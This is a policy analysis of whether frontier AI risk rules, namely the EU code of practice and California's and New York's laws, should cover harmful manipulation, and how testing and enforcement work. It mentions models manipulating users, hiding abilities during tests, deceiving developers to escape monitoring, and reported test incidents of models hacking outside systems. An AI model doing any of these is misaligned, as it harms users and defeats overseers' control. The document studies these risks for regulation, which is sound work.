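# Harmful manipulation and epistemic harm in frontier AI risk rules

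## What frontier risk lists do and what counts as manipulation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind the leading chat assistants and software agents. Since 2025 the European Union and several American states have written rules for the companies that build them. These rules tend to name a few severe dangers and require developers to check each new model for them before release. The named dangers make up the frontier AI risk list. The familiar entries are weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over the AI itself. Rule-makers disagree about whether the list should include the manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

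The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) requires companies to assess their models for four specified dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53 (2025), in force since January 2026, requires them to assess "catastrophic risk", which it limits to mass casualties or billion-dollar property losses from a short list of incidents. Manipulation as such is not on that list. A company that releases the same model in both places could therefore run a full manipulation assessment for the EU and legally leave manipulation out of its Californian documents.

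The two texts also differ in legal force, since SB 53 is a statute and the EU code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and prove compliance another way. The Commission's AI Office can enforce those requirements from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

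### What a place on the list sets off

For each specified danger, a developer that has signed the EU code writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the results with "systemic risk tiers", which are risk levels it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, must be based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and must include at least one level that the model has not reached. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. By the time the model reaches the market, the developer must have given the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to proceed and names the conditions under which the justification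 would no longer hold.

Because manipulation is one of the code's four specified risks, a signatory must also define a measurable, capability-based tier for it, even if manipulation does not suit such a tier. The code allows other criteria only for further systemic risks that a developer identifies itself, such as risks to public mental health, and only if the developer finds that tiers do not suit them.

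Such a tier is easiest to see in another field, cybersecurity. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for a hypothetical developer. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches a cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must then guard the model more closely against theft and check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

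SB 53 requires less but follows similar logic. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they apply, and how they review both when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model.

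Both regimes leave the developer to set its own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that their frameworks had become more complete but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear authority over decisions. Listing a danger obliges a company to look for it and record what it found, but how demanding the standard is depends a good deal on the company.

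### Thresholds, uplift and safety cases

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or blocks release. Biological weapons are the clearest example of the reasoning behind these thresholds. The worry is usually that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a weapon, so testers try to measure uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the model than without it.

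The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial of this kind run by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the difference between the groups' scores was the measure of uplift. The groups were small, and drafting a plan falls far short of acquiring a weapon, but the trial had a defined task, a baseline and a score.

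A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For biological weapons, a developer can argue that the model falls below the threshold, or that the safeguards are strong enough even if it does not. Anthropic could not make the first argument for Claude Opus 4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad scientific review, tests had not definitively shown that the model reached the threshold, but the company could not rule it out and released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. The EU code requires signatories to provide a written justification, effectively a safety case, for manipulation just as for weapons.

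### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

A developer must define manipulation before setting a threshold for it. The most developed definition comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), a team largely at Google DeepMind. Their paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through incentives that a person cannot refuse, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way that the target could, at least in theory, resist.

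Persuasion can be either rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. In the blog post *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Helen King of Google DeepMind (2026) contrasts a model that offers facts to help someone make a well-informed healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one.

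Under this scheme, deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, a chatbot that exploits a user's loneliness to keep the conversation going may never say anything untrue. The EU code's glossary extends the term "deception" to cover a model that hides its abilities during a test or otherwise undermines oversight. This helps explain why the word appears in the code under loss of control as well as under manipulation.

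Two years later, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used the same framework for experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They treat "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" as synonyms because they consider circumventing someone's capacity to reason harmful in itself. They also distinguish manipulation from nudging, which rearranges the choices in front of a person. These distinctions are less firm than the definitions suggest, even across papers that share a framework and two authors. El-Sayed and colleagues include default settings, a standard form of nudge, among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. They also list threats as a manipulative strategy, although threats are the defining feature of coercion.

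Intent is another difficulty, because Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing reason, and it is hard to establish what a language model does deliberately. The 2024 definition avoids this problem by describing outputs. A message counts as manipulative if it is likely to change what the reader believes, prefers or does, and if it works by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts in a way likely to damage the reader's judgement. A tester can look for these features in a transcript without having to work out what the model intends.

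Real conversations can mix these categories. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records continuing disagreement among researchers about where the line falls. This is awkward for developers who have to report measurements, because the number of messages they count as manipulative depends on the definition. Definitions also vary in the rules themselves, since the EU code names persuasion itself, alongside deception and personalised targeting, as a means by which harmful manipulation can occur.

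### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can harm a person in two ways. Process harm is the wrong of bypassing or impairing the target's reasoning, whatever happens next. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds. If a model frightens a patient into taking a medicine that turns out to help, it causes process harm but no outcome harm. Many philosophers regard the process as a *pro tanto* wrong, one that always counts against an act even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it.

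On this account, rational persuasion does no process harm, but its outcome can still be harmful. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, who then develops an eating disorder. Encouragement to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. A developer who looks only at outcomes would have to know a great deal about each user.

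That is part of their case for focusing on process. People agree more readily that manipulative methods are wrong than about which outcomes are bad, and outcomes have many causes besides the conversation. They also argue that curbing manipulative methods would prevent many harmful outcomes. This last argument depends on the methods working, and later evidence weakens it. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

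Their experiments use a separate proxy for each harm. They measure process harm by propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change. Both proxies are imperfect, and the efficacy score also counts changes of mind produced by honest argument, which is why the researchers call it "persuasive" efficacy. Since ethics boards would not allow them to seriously harm volunteers, they have to infer the danger from small, safe effects.

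The distinction determines what a regulator has to prove. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Under a rule aimed at process, a regulator could act on the transcript alone, but the rule would also cover manipulation that failed or did no harm.

### Epistemic harm, with and without a manipulator

Manipulation is one kind of epistemic harm, which is damage to people's ability, individually or collectively, to form true and independent beliefs. Such harm can happen in three distinct ways, and a risk list may cover only one of them.

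*A person uses a model to manipulate others.* The model is a tool here, as it is for someone trying to make a bioweapon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a risk taxonomy with entries for large-scale disinformation campaigns and for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of misuse on a small scale with phishing emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-generated profile of the target. Uplift carries over fairly naturally, since a tester can ask how much better the propagandist or fraudster does with the model than without it.

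*A model manipulates its own user.* This can happen without any outsider being involved, and even if the developer only wanted satisfied customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement, including some companion chatbots, fostered psychological dependence. It also notes that training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating the people who rate it. Uplift is the wrong measure here because the user is the victim and the model isn't helping anyone do harm. A tester would want to measure the model's propensity to manipulate users in ordinary use.

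*Harm can arise even when no one intends it and no single answer uses a manipulative tactic.* *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the phrase "epistemic side effects" for changes that an AI system makes to people's beliefs because nobody told it not to. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the harm to fluent, finished answers that replace a person's own weighing of evidence, even when the answers are accurate. If that is right, a model could pass every test for manipulation and still cause this harm. The evidence is thin, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls society-wide effects from eroded autonomy highly speculative and says that methods for detecting them are lacking.

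*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, makes similar distinctions. Its coding rules separate misuse from harm that arises while people use a system for its evident purpose, and they class any harm that exists only in aggregate as systemic. A scam is misuse, while dependence on a companion app would normally count as harm from using the app for its purpose. A slow narrowing of what a population reads and believes may leave no single incident to record.

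There are three main positions on how frontier AI rules should treat manipulation. Some hold that it belongs on the risk list beside weapons and cyberattacks, because a capable enough model could distort the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Others would leave it off and reserve frontier rules for physical and financial catastrophes, where a developer can more plausibly define a threshold and test for it. A third group would regulate conduct and use, by prohibiting manipulative practices and policing the settings where they do damage, instead of inferring the danger from a model's capabilities.

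## The case for listing manipulation: the EU code of practice

Supporters of listing manipulation can point to the AI Act, which obliges developers of the most advanced models to deal with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) sets three conditions for such a risk. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it. Unlike SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, this definition sets no minimum number of casualties or dollar amount of damage.

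The Act's preamble consists of numbered recitals, which guide the reading of the articles but create no duties themselves. *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and negative effects on democratic processes. It also refers to risks that "international approaches" have identified, including disinformation that threatens democratic values and human rights.

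The word "manipulation" does not appear in the recital. The code's entry on manipulation presumably developed from disinformation, which is a somewhat different subject. Disinformation is false content, whereas manipulation is a kind of influence that can rely on true statements, take place in a private conversation and aim at what people do as well as what they believe. On the other hand, false content that spreads with no plan behind it fits the recital better than the code's entry.

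Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The article does not name the individual risks, so the code's drafters had to write the list. A developer that proves compliance without the code has no explicit duty to assess manipulation. It could argue that manipulation is not a systemic risk at all, although recital 110 would make that hard to defend for influence on elections.

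### Three drafts and a complaint

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The chairs for the safety chapter were Matthias Samwald, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They released a first draft in November 2024 (IEU Monitoring, 2024), a second in December, and a third on 11 March 2025. By the third draft, the chairs had reduced the safety rules to 16 commitments, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final text has ten. It was due in May but came out in July, three weeks before the legal deadline, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

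The code's first draft listed persuasion and manipulation alongside large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, discrimination had moved to a secondary list, while manipulation remained on the main list with weapons and cyberattack.

Members of the European Parliament and democracy groups complained that the final list was too narrow and too vague. The complaint about narrowness concerns how the *Code of Practice* divides risks between two lists. Appendix 1.4 contains the four specified risks, which every signatory must assess. Appendix 1.1 contains five broad types of risk, such as risks to fundamental rights, with examples that include public mental health, non-discrimination, freedom of expression, democratic processes and concentration of power. A signatory must draw on these examples when it compiles a list of candidates, but it decides which of them are systemic risks stemming from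 its model. If a company finds no systemic risk to democratic processes beyond manipulation, it has to describe how it reached that view but need do little else.

The critics are right that developers use their own judgement to decide whether to address most harms to democracy and rights. Addressing those harms is not entirely optional, however, because the AI Office can read the developer's reasoning and dispute it. The entry on manipulation is also vague, since it leaves most of its important words undefined.

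### The definition, element by element

Appendix 1.4 defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and it can work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition also includes cases where a model significantly enhances anyone's ability to use these methods, "particularly through multi-turn interactions" and where people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it.

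The code's glossary has no entry for either word in "strategic distortion." "Strategic" presumably requires that someone, or the model itself, is pursuing a goal, in which case a factual error repeated to millions of users would not qualify. "Distortion" has to separate manipulation from ordinary influence, since the definition doesn't require manipulation to bypass reason. To apply the term, a developer needs some idea of what people would have believed or done without the model's influence. This is easy enough when a model gives voters the wrong polling date, and much harder when it makes an accurate but one-sided case for a tax cut to a million people, giving each the arguments most likely to persuade them.

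The word "enabling" suggests that someone else uses the model to manipulate people. Unlike the entries on weapons and cyberattack, however, the entry on manipulation does not refer to "malicious actors", so it could cover a lawful political campaign or the developer's own product. It could probably also cover a model that manipulates users without being directed to, because Appendix 1.3 includes a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive among the possible sources of systemic risk.

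The code covers manipulation of either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and the two call for different tests. A small average effect on opinion could be serious across an electorate. For a decision-maker, such as a minister or a central banker, the test is whether a model could greatly influence one well-informed and probably well-advised person. The code gives no figure for a large population and no list of high-stakes posts.

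Harm that a chatbot does to a single ordinary user falls outside both alternatives. If a companion app makes a few thousand lonely people dependent on it, its developer would more naturally consider the problem under public mental health, one of the examples in Appendix 1.1. If the same app has a hundred million users, it is covered only if a product that treats everyone the same way counts as "targeting" a large population, and the text supports either reading.

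*Multi-turn interactions.* A turn is one message and its reply. Over many turns, a model can learn what worries a person, answer each objection and build trust. A test that uses a single persuasive essay would miss all of this. The word "particularly" means that long conversations are a priority, but one-off messages are still covered.

*Undetectability.* The definition covers both people who happen not to notice the influence and people who could not reasonably have noticed it. Telling users they are talking to an AI would not settle whether they noticed the influence or could have, because they may know it is an AI without knowing that somebody has instructed it to steer them towards a product or a political party.

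The code also does not specify the baseline for "significantly enhancing". A developer could compare its model with a skilled human campaigner, last year's model or a campaign without AI, and might reach a different conclusion each time. The weapons entry has a similar gap, but the phrase "barriers to entry" at least points to novices who could not have succeeded without the model.

### Does manipulation meet the code's own criteria?

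Appendix 1.2 of the *Code of Practice* sets out the criteria for a systemic risk. Signatories use them to decide which of the risks they identify themselves are systemic. They do not have to apply the criteria to the four specified risks, because the drafters had already decided that those are systemic. Readers can still check that decision against the criteria.

The code gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Manipulation can easily propagate at scale, because thousands of products can run on one model. It could also plausibly have an impact on the Union market if it affects elections or fundamental rights. The third condition, that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, is harder to meet. If a cheap, two-year-old model persuades people about as well as the newest one, the danger may be real but it does not come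 from the frontier. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs urged the Commission to interpret the systemic-risk obligations as covering only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. By that standard, manipulation belongs on the list only if more capable models are meaningfully better at it.

Six further characteristics strengthen the case but are not required. One is whether the risk grows with capability, which raises the same empirical question. Another is whether it grows with reach, and manipulation arguably fits this one best of the four specified risks. One person with a dangerous biological protocol can be enough to cause a catastrophe, but a persuasive model usually has to talk to a great many people before it changes an election, so the hazard depends partly on how many users the developer has.

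The code's criterion for velocity is whether a risk can materialise fast enough to outpace mitigations. Whether manipulation meets it depends on the scenario. A gradual shift in what a population believes leaves years for a response, but a campaign in the last week before a vote may be over before researchers have collected any data. Because the election date is fixed, mitigations have to take effect before then.

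The evidence on reversibility is also mixed, because the effects of manipulation are harder to reverse in institutions than in people's beliefs. People can change their minds back, and some of the effect of a persuasive conversation may fade without any intervention. But a government can't easily rerun a referendum held in the meantime, and a treaty that a minister signed on false advice remains signed. Tests on volunteers mostly measure the effect on beliefs.

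Asymmetry means that a few actors can cause disproportionate harm. A small team with a capable model might hold as many tailored conversations as a campaign with thousands of staff, which would greatly widen the range of groups able to attempt manipulation on that scale. But the team would still need access to an audience and would compete with every other source of influence on it. The asymmetry criterion applies more clearly when the target is a single decision-maker.

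The remaining characteristic is that one risk can set off others. The case that manipulation can do this is fairly strong, because people operate the safeguards against the other dangers. If a model could talk an engineer into granting it wider access, manipulation would lead to loss of control. The code lists deception as a possible origin of loss of control, so its drafters evidently expected some overlap.

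On this test, manipulation is a respectable candidate for listing, but its link to frontier capability is a serious weakness. Supporters of listing it have two further arguments that do not appear in Appendix 1.2. The first is that if victims often can't tell that anyone has manipulated them, they won't complain, and a regulator who waits for complaints will learn of the harm late or never. The developer can look for manipulation before release, using access that outsiders normally lack, including versions of the model with few safeguards and records of how people use the model.

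The other argument is precaution. A recital to the safety chapter commits signatories to the precautionary principle, especially where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment. They are to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Supporters of listing therefore see thin evidence of mass manipulation today as a reason to keep measuring. This is a good argument for requiring developers to assess manipulation, but a weaker one for any particular limit on release, since a developer that can't measure the harm also can't tell how much of it a given limit would prevent.

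### What Measure 4.1 requires

Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice* requires signatories to set measurable, capability-based tiers for each specified risk. Signatories may also include other metrics in a tier, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk.

The required tier above the model's current level prevents a developer from using a scale on which the model is already at the top and no later improvement would trigger anything. The developer must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier in its framework, the document that sets out its safety process. It must estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. For manipulation, this amounts to publishing a method for measuring influence, or at least disclosing it to the AI Office, and forecasting how fast influence will grow.

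The exception for risks that do not suit tiers does not apply to the four risks listed in Appendix 1.4. Manipulation is one of them, so a developer would have to write a capability tier for it even if the developer had proved that no such tier can capture it.

The code does not explain this rule. The drafters probably wanted to stop companies from switching to vaguer standards for the most serious dangers. The rule makes sense for cyberattacks, where a developer can count the tasks that a model completes. For manipulation, it may be counterproductive if a developer meets the requirement with a number that is easy to measure but a poor indicator of the danger.

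Tiers may include propensities, so a developer could define a tier by both how strongly a model can shift opinions and how often it uses manipulative tactics without being asked to. It could not define a tier by propensity alone, because every tier must include capability.

The developer then applies its tiers with a safety margin, which has to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. The developer may therefore have to treat a score just below a tier as reaching it.

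### One model, from scenario to report

A signatory must finalise its framework at least two weeks before putting a new chat model on the EU market.

The developer begins with scenarios. One might describe a consultancy that uses the model to hold tailored conversations with half a million voters, and another might describe an intelligence service that uses it to cultivate a ministry official over several months. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, as long as the number and detail are "appropriate". The developer also gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as published research, incident databases and interviews with people in vulnerable groups.

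The evaluations that follow must be reproducible and have external validity, which means that the results are a fair guide to what happens outside the test. A developer that measures how far paid volunteers change their answers in a survey has to document how this setting differs from an election. The testers must also get as much out of the model as the people in the scenarios could. If the imagined consultancy would retrain the model on successful campaign messages, the testers can't just use the standard chatbot and report that it declined to help. The code treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

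Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Manipulation testing is a young field, so some developers may rely on this exception.

The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may give this estimate in words, for example as "unlikely" in probability and "high" in impact. This seems odd alongside Measure 4.1, which requires the tier against which the developer judges the model to be measurable. In practice the tier will probably matter more, because it gives a definite result.

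A developer might set its tier at a shift in opinion larger than trained human campaigners achieve in conversations of the same length. If the model scores a little below that tier but within the safety margin, the developer treats the tier as reached. It adds monitoring for coordinated political use, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and then repeats the assessment, this time testing whether those safeguards withstand people who try to defeat them. The developer can release the model if the risk is now acceptable under its own criteria.

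Some company frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a developer considers going further because its rivals may be deploying unsafe systems. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Developers could be especially tempted to use them for manipulation, arguing that several rival models already persuade people equally well and that one more adds little risk.

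The report to the AI Office must contain the justification for release, the evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it immediately submits an interim version with the justification. Signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to find out what tier a company set for manipulation or compare it with another company's.

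After release, developers of top models generally update the report every six months and monitor how people use the model. They also report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Manipulation has no category of its own, so a covert campaign that changed many people's votes would not obviously trigger a report unless it broke one of those laws or caused another listed harm.

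A developer can skip much of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks it found acceptable. Apart from negligible differences, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general ability and on benchmarks specific to the risk, and there must be no other known reason to expect more danger. This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but it works for manipulation only if there is a quick and reliable benchmark for it.

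### Who has signed, and what they are still working out

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The 21 include Amazon, IBM, Cohere, the French developer Mistral AI and a number of small European firms. The safety chapter does not apply to most of the small firms, because it covers only models with systemic risk. The chairs wrote it assuming that five to fifteen companies would have to comply with it.

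Meta, the most prominent company not to sign the code, had declined as of January 2026, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. None of the four appears on the Commission's September list. Their absence leaves an important gap in the code's coverage of manipulation, because several of them release models that anyone can download and modify, and Meta also runs some of the largest social networks.

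Signing benefits providers because the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code, as it explained in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). But adhering to the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

The signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. In March 2026, eight months after the code's publication, the taskforce was still discussing scenarios for harmful manipulation. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, proposed sorting them by the context in which people are exposed to the influence. Under this scheme, a long private exchange with a chatbot would presumably belong in a different group from a generated post in a news feed. The idea has merit because context affects how much a model can learn about its target, whether the target can notice the influence, and who can monitor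 it.

The process starts with scenarios, and the evaluations and estimates build on them. Yet companies had been releasing models under the code for months while they and the regulator were still discussing which situations to assess. Some gaps are normal in a new rule, and the taskforce exists to deal with them, but any tier for manipulation that a company wrote in that first year was based on its own idea of the threat.

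CADE reports that at the taskforce's July meeting, the AI Office presented ways to complement pre-release tests with data on how people use a model. This data may be more useful for manipulation than for biological weapons, because a campaign of influence leaves a pattern across many conversations, while the danger of a weapon can lie in a single request.

In September 2026 the Commission still had the July 2025 text of the code on its page and had announced no revision there. The chairs had recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years. On that schedule, the first opportunity to rewrite the entry on manipulation or loosen the requirement for tiers would come in mid-2027.

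### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They allow it to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office's first step was to send formal requests for information on 24 August, and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, and a Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*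 also lists cybersecurity as a subject. Such requests can precede a formal investigation but do not open one.

In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during testing, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to say this in connection with specific incidents. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was pressing both companies for answers about the cyberattacks.

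A further set of questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the two companies had made in response. It also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These topics all belong under cyber offence and loss of control. None of these public accounts mentions manipulation, although the unpublished questions on Article 55 may well include it.

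An authority with limited staff will naturally begin with models that have broken into other organisations' computers. But the pattern also exposes a weakness in the case for listing manipulation. A hack has a victim who notices, a date and a log file, so the regulator has something specific to ask about. If manipulation is as hard to detect as the code's definition suggests, it will seldom produce such an incident, and enforcement will depend almost entirely on what developers report about themselves. In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament made a similar point about the whole regime. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they objected that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check them, including evaluation results.

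Officials may yet come to consider manipulation by looking at consumer products. The Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, met on 16 November and discussed AI companions as one possible subject for future advice.

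## The case for leaving manipulation off: US frontier AI laws and bills

American legislators have largely avoided the problem of harms that nobody notices by confining their frontier laws to disasters that would be hard to miss. California's SB 53 set the pattern. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

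- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts only if it meets the harm threshold, the single-incident condition and one of these three conduct tests. Even then, the law excludes risks from information that a model outputs if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property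 damage.

The exclusion for public information makes most sense for weapons, since a model that repeats a textbook chapter on toxins adds little to what a library offers. It would suit manipulation poorly even if manipulation were on the list. A propagandist's claims are usually public already, and the model adds to them by choosing which claim to put to which person and by keeping the conversation going.

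### Three cases under the Californian definition

*A covert election campaign.* A foreign intelligence service uses a frontier model to run thousands of fake personas, which talk with voters for a month and change the result of a close election. The model has materially contributed to the result, and a court might well treat the campaign as a single incident. But the case fails the harm test because nobody has died or lost property. It also fails the conduct test, because the model did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and officers supervised it throughout. It would fail that test even without their supervision, since election interference is not one of the listed crimes. If the campaign provoked a riot in which 60 people died, it would probably still fail the conduct test.

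Suppose someone tells an AI agent to raise money and then leaves it alone. The agent invents an investment fund and persuades 40,000 people to send it an average of $30,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total. This is theft by false pretense, which means obtaining property through a lie, and it is on SB 53's list of conduct. The law defines property as "tangible or intangible", which should include money. It does not define "incident", but one scheme run by one agent could reasonably count. SB 53 therefore reaches manipulation of the public when it is also theft, on an enormous scale, with no human in charge. If a gang supervised the agent, the case would fail the conduct test even though the victims lost just as much. If the agent instead spread a false rumour that reduced the value of shares by $1.2 billion, the losses would not count.

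*Years of declining trust in news.* People come to rely on chatbot summaries, synthetic articles multiply, and the share of the public that trusts any news source falls by a third over several years. A developer might foresee this, but it doesn't meet the rest of the definition because there is no single incident, no listed conduct, and no death or property loss traceable to the decline. Because several companies' models are involved, each developer could also deny that its own model made a material contribution.

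Manipulation can still matter in California as a means to a listed harm. A developer must assess the risk that its model will manipulate people to escape human control and cause a disaster of the required size. But deception is a reportable "critical safety incident" only when a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, so misleading voters, even ten million of them, would not trigger a report on that ground. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

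A company may still write about manipulation in its framework, though it is less clear that California could enforce that part. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own frontier AI framework, but the law defines that framework as protocols for catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer might advise putting manipulation in a separate document.

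### New York, other states and the vetoed SB 1047

New York's RAISE Act originally defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that term with California's definition, almost word for word. The amendment keeps California's three kinds of conduct, single-incident requirement and exclusions. Like California's law, the only deception it counts as a safety incident is deception of the developer. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

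Officials could propose adding manipulation more easily under New York's law than under California's. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and developers covered, but its remit does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. From 2028, New York's new AI office will publish an annual report that can recommend any change to the law, including adding manipulation to the risks it covers.

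*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares six state bills with the EU code. Every state bill covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most add loss of control. Only the EU code adds large-scale manipulation. Illinois SB 315, which legislators passed in 2026, requires outside audits, which California and New York do not, so a state can tighten its checks without covering more risks. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows California's thresholds, while Michigan HB 4668 keeps the older threshold of 100 deaths and has no category for loss of control.

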